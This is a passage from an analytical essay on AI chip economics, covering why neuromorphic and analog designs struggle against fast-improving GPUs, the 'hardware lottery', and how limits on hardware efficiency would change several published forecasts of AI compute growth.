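The CPU rows measure speed and the last row measures energy efficiency, but comparing them helps explain why Google's first TPU had an easier target than neuromorphic and analog chips do. The TPU competed with processors that had almost stopped improving. Neuromorphic and analog chips have to compete with GPUs, which improve nearly as fast as CPUs did in the 1980s. A twofold lead, like Loihi 2's over the Jetson board, would disappear in about the time it takes to design and manufacture a successor. If GPU progress slows because conventional chips are near their limits, alternative designs will become more attractive, since any lead they gain will last longer.

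The number of chips sold matters too. Suppose a new design costs $500 million before the first chip is sold. That adds $625 to the cost of each chip if 800,000 are sold, but $50,000, more than an H100 costs, if only 10,000 are. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so Google can easily bear such a cost, but a start-up with a few customers can't.

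The market also has to stay the same long enough for the chip to reach it. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen et al.) notes that AI models change within months, while hardware takes years to develop. Models have kept using matrix multiplication through every change so far, which is why TPUs have kept their value. A chip that depends on one type of network is a riskier investment.

Money for chip design is not scarce now. AI chip sales in Epoch AI's data total about $60 billion for the last quarter of 2025, up from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out. One percent of chip sales in the last quarter of 2025 would pay for the hypothetical $500 million design.

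That money has so far gone mostly to chips that resemble GPUs or TPUs, and the two designs are converging. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia has added hardware for neural networks since 2017, first for matrix multiplication, and later for moving blocks of a matrix between memories and adding up results. Amazon designed its Trainium chips around such blocks from the start. Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens, and Amazon's cheap supply chain explains only part of its result. This is good evidence that designers can still improve on Nvidia's architecture, but these chips are still digital matrix processors with external memory.

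### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is the best idea. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had developed convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard training method, but both had to wait for hardware that could run them at scale. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. Hooker notes that another group did the same a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

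Once researchers have GPUs, they look for methods that run well on GPUs, and chip designers build for the methods researchers use, which makes other approaches harder to develop. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks. Their operations run badly on GPUs and TPUs, so few people can test how good they might become. Chen and colleagues see the same problem across the field: "Today's algorithms are designed around yesterday's systems".

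This problem affects neuromorphic hardware more than any other design in use. Engineers usually train spiking networks on GPUs, and comparisons with GPUs mostly use tasks and models developed on GPUs. Neglect could therefore explain part of the hardware's disappointing record, and a decade of work on spiking algorithms might find better ones.

But the lottery can't explain all of it. The energy needed to read a weight and deliver a spike doesn't depend on how many researchers work on neuromorphic chips, and language models whose neurons fire often would still waste energy on event-driven hardware. Large GPU makers have also adopted the ideas that help most, including skipping zeros, using numbers with very few bits and, with Groq's technology, storing weights on the chip. Peake's list of architectures with real deployments contains GPUs, TPU-style arrays, Cerebras's wafer-sized processors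 and Groq's chips, but no neuromorphic design.

AI could weaken the lottery by making chips cheaper to design. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in a future TPU. The agent also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These savings are small because people had already optimised both. AI may have a larger effect by lowering the fixed cost of design. If it cut the $500 million in the example to $50 million, a maker selling 10,000 chips would have to recover only $5,000 of design cost on each, and many more unusual designs would be worth trying.

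### What forecasts assume about hardware

Four well-known works make very different assumptions about what happens when scaling slows.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. It assumes that the price of computation will halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling roughly a millionfold. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), from Epoch AI, uses transistor size and the number of cores to project that GPU speed will level off between 2027 and 2035. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if AI systems take over improving chips. Chen and colleagues set a goal of a thousandfold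 gain in efficiency in ten years.

| Work | With tenfold headroom over Rubin | With headroom up to the silicon limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Electricity becomes half the cost of computation around 2050 | The same happens around 2060 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | Efficiency runs out around 2033, inside their window | Efficiency can rise until about 2040 |
| Chen and colleagues | Better models must supply a factor of 100 | Better models must supply a factor of about 35 |
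| Davidson and colleagues | Chip design improves by about 3 more doublings | Chip design improves by about 7 more doublings |

The cost of electricity limits how far computing can follow Cotra's price curve. She could leave it aside in 2020, when it was a small part of the total cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. With that energy, a chip ten times as efficient as Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic could perform at most 7 × 10^20 operations, even if the chip itself were free. Cotra's curve starts at about 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020 and rises a millionfold to 10^23, about 140 times this ceiling. Even a chip at the estimated limit of silicon would reach only a tenth of Cotra's final figure.

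Her median date for transformative AI, about 2050, is less vulnerable to a low ceiling than the end of the curve. Twelve price halvings by then would give 4 × 10^20 operations per dollar, which fits under the low ceiling if chips become very cheap. Performance per dollar has also grown faster than she assumed, by 49% a year rather than 32%. Low headroom would mainly affect the later half of her distribution, where people would still need cheaper computation to build transformative AI.

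Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected a plateau at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second in 32-bit numbers, which is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's speed. Their model inferred the relation between transistors and performance from past GPUs, so it left little room for designers to change it. Rubin performs 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second in 4-bit numbers, far above their range. That doesn't refute a projection for 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers no longer depend on that format. Their plateau is best read as a forecast of the gains from transistors, with any remaining gains from number formats, memory and layout added to it.

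A thousandfold gain in ten years requires efficiency to double every year. Hardware improving at 40% a year would provide a factor of 29, so better models would have to provide the remaining factor of 35. If hardware gains stop at a factor of ten, models have to provide a factor of 100, the top of the range Dally expects from them. Chen and colleagues define their goal as useful results per joule, so energy saved by using a smaller model for the same work counts fully toward it, which makes the goal less sensitive to hardware limits than it sounds.

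Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology or chip production. In the chip-technology loop, better chips run more AI researchers, who design better chips. Headroom limits how far this loop can raise efficiency, and the strength of the feedback determines how quickly it does so. Suppose efficiency first doubles in two years and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last. Headroom of a factor of 10 would then be used up in about 5 years instead of 7, and a factor of 200 in about 8 years instead of 15. With such feedback, a large headroom could run out quickly, but it would support a much steeper rise in computation until then.

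Design is only part of that loop, because factories still have to make the chips. Davidson and colleagues expect new chip technology to take longer to reach the market than new software, and new factories to take longer still. If architecture has only a factor of ten left, the chip-technology loop ends after just over three doublings, and further growth has to come from better software and more factories and power plants.
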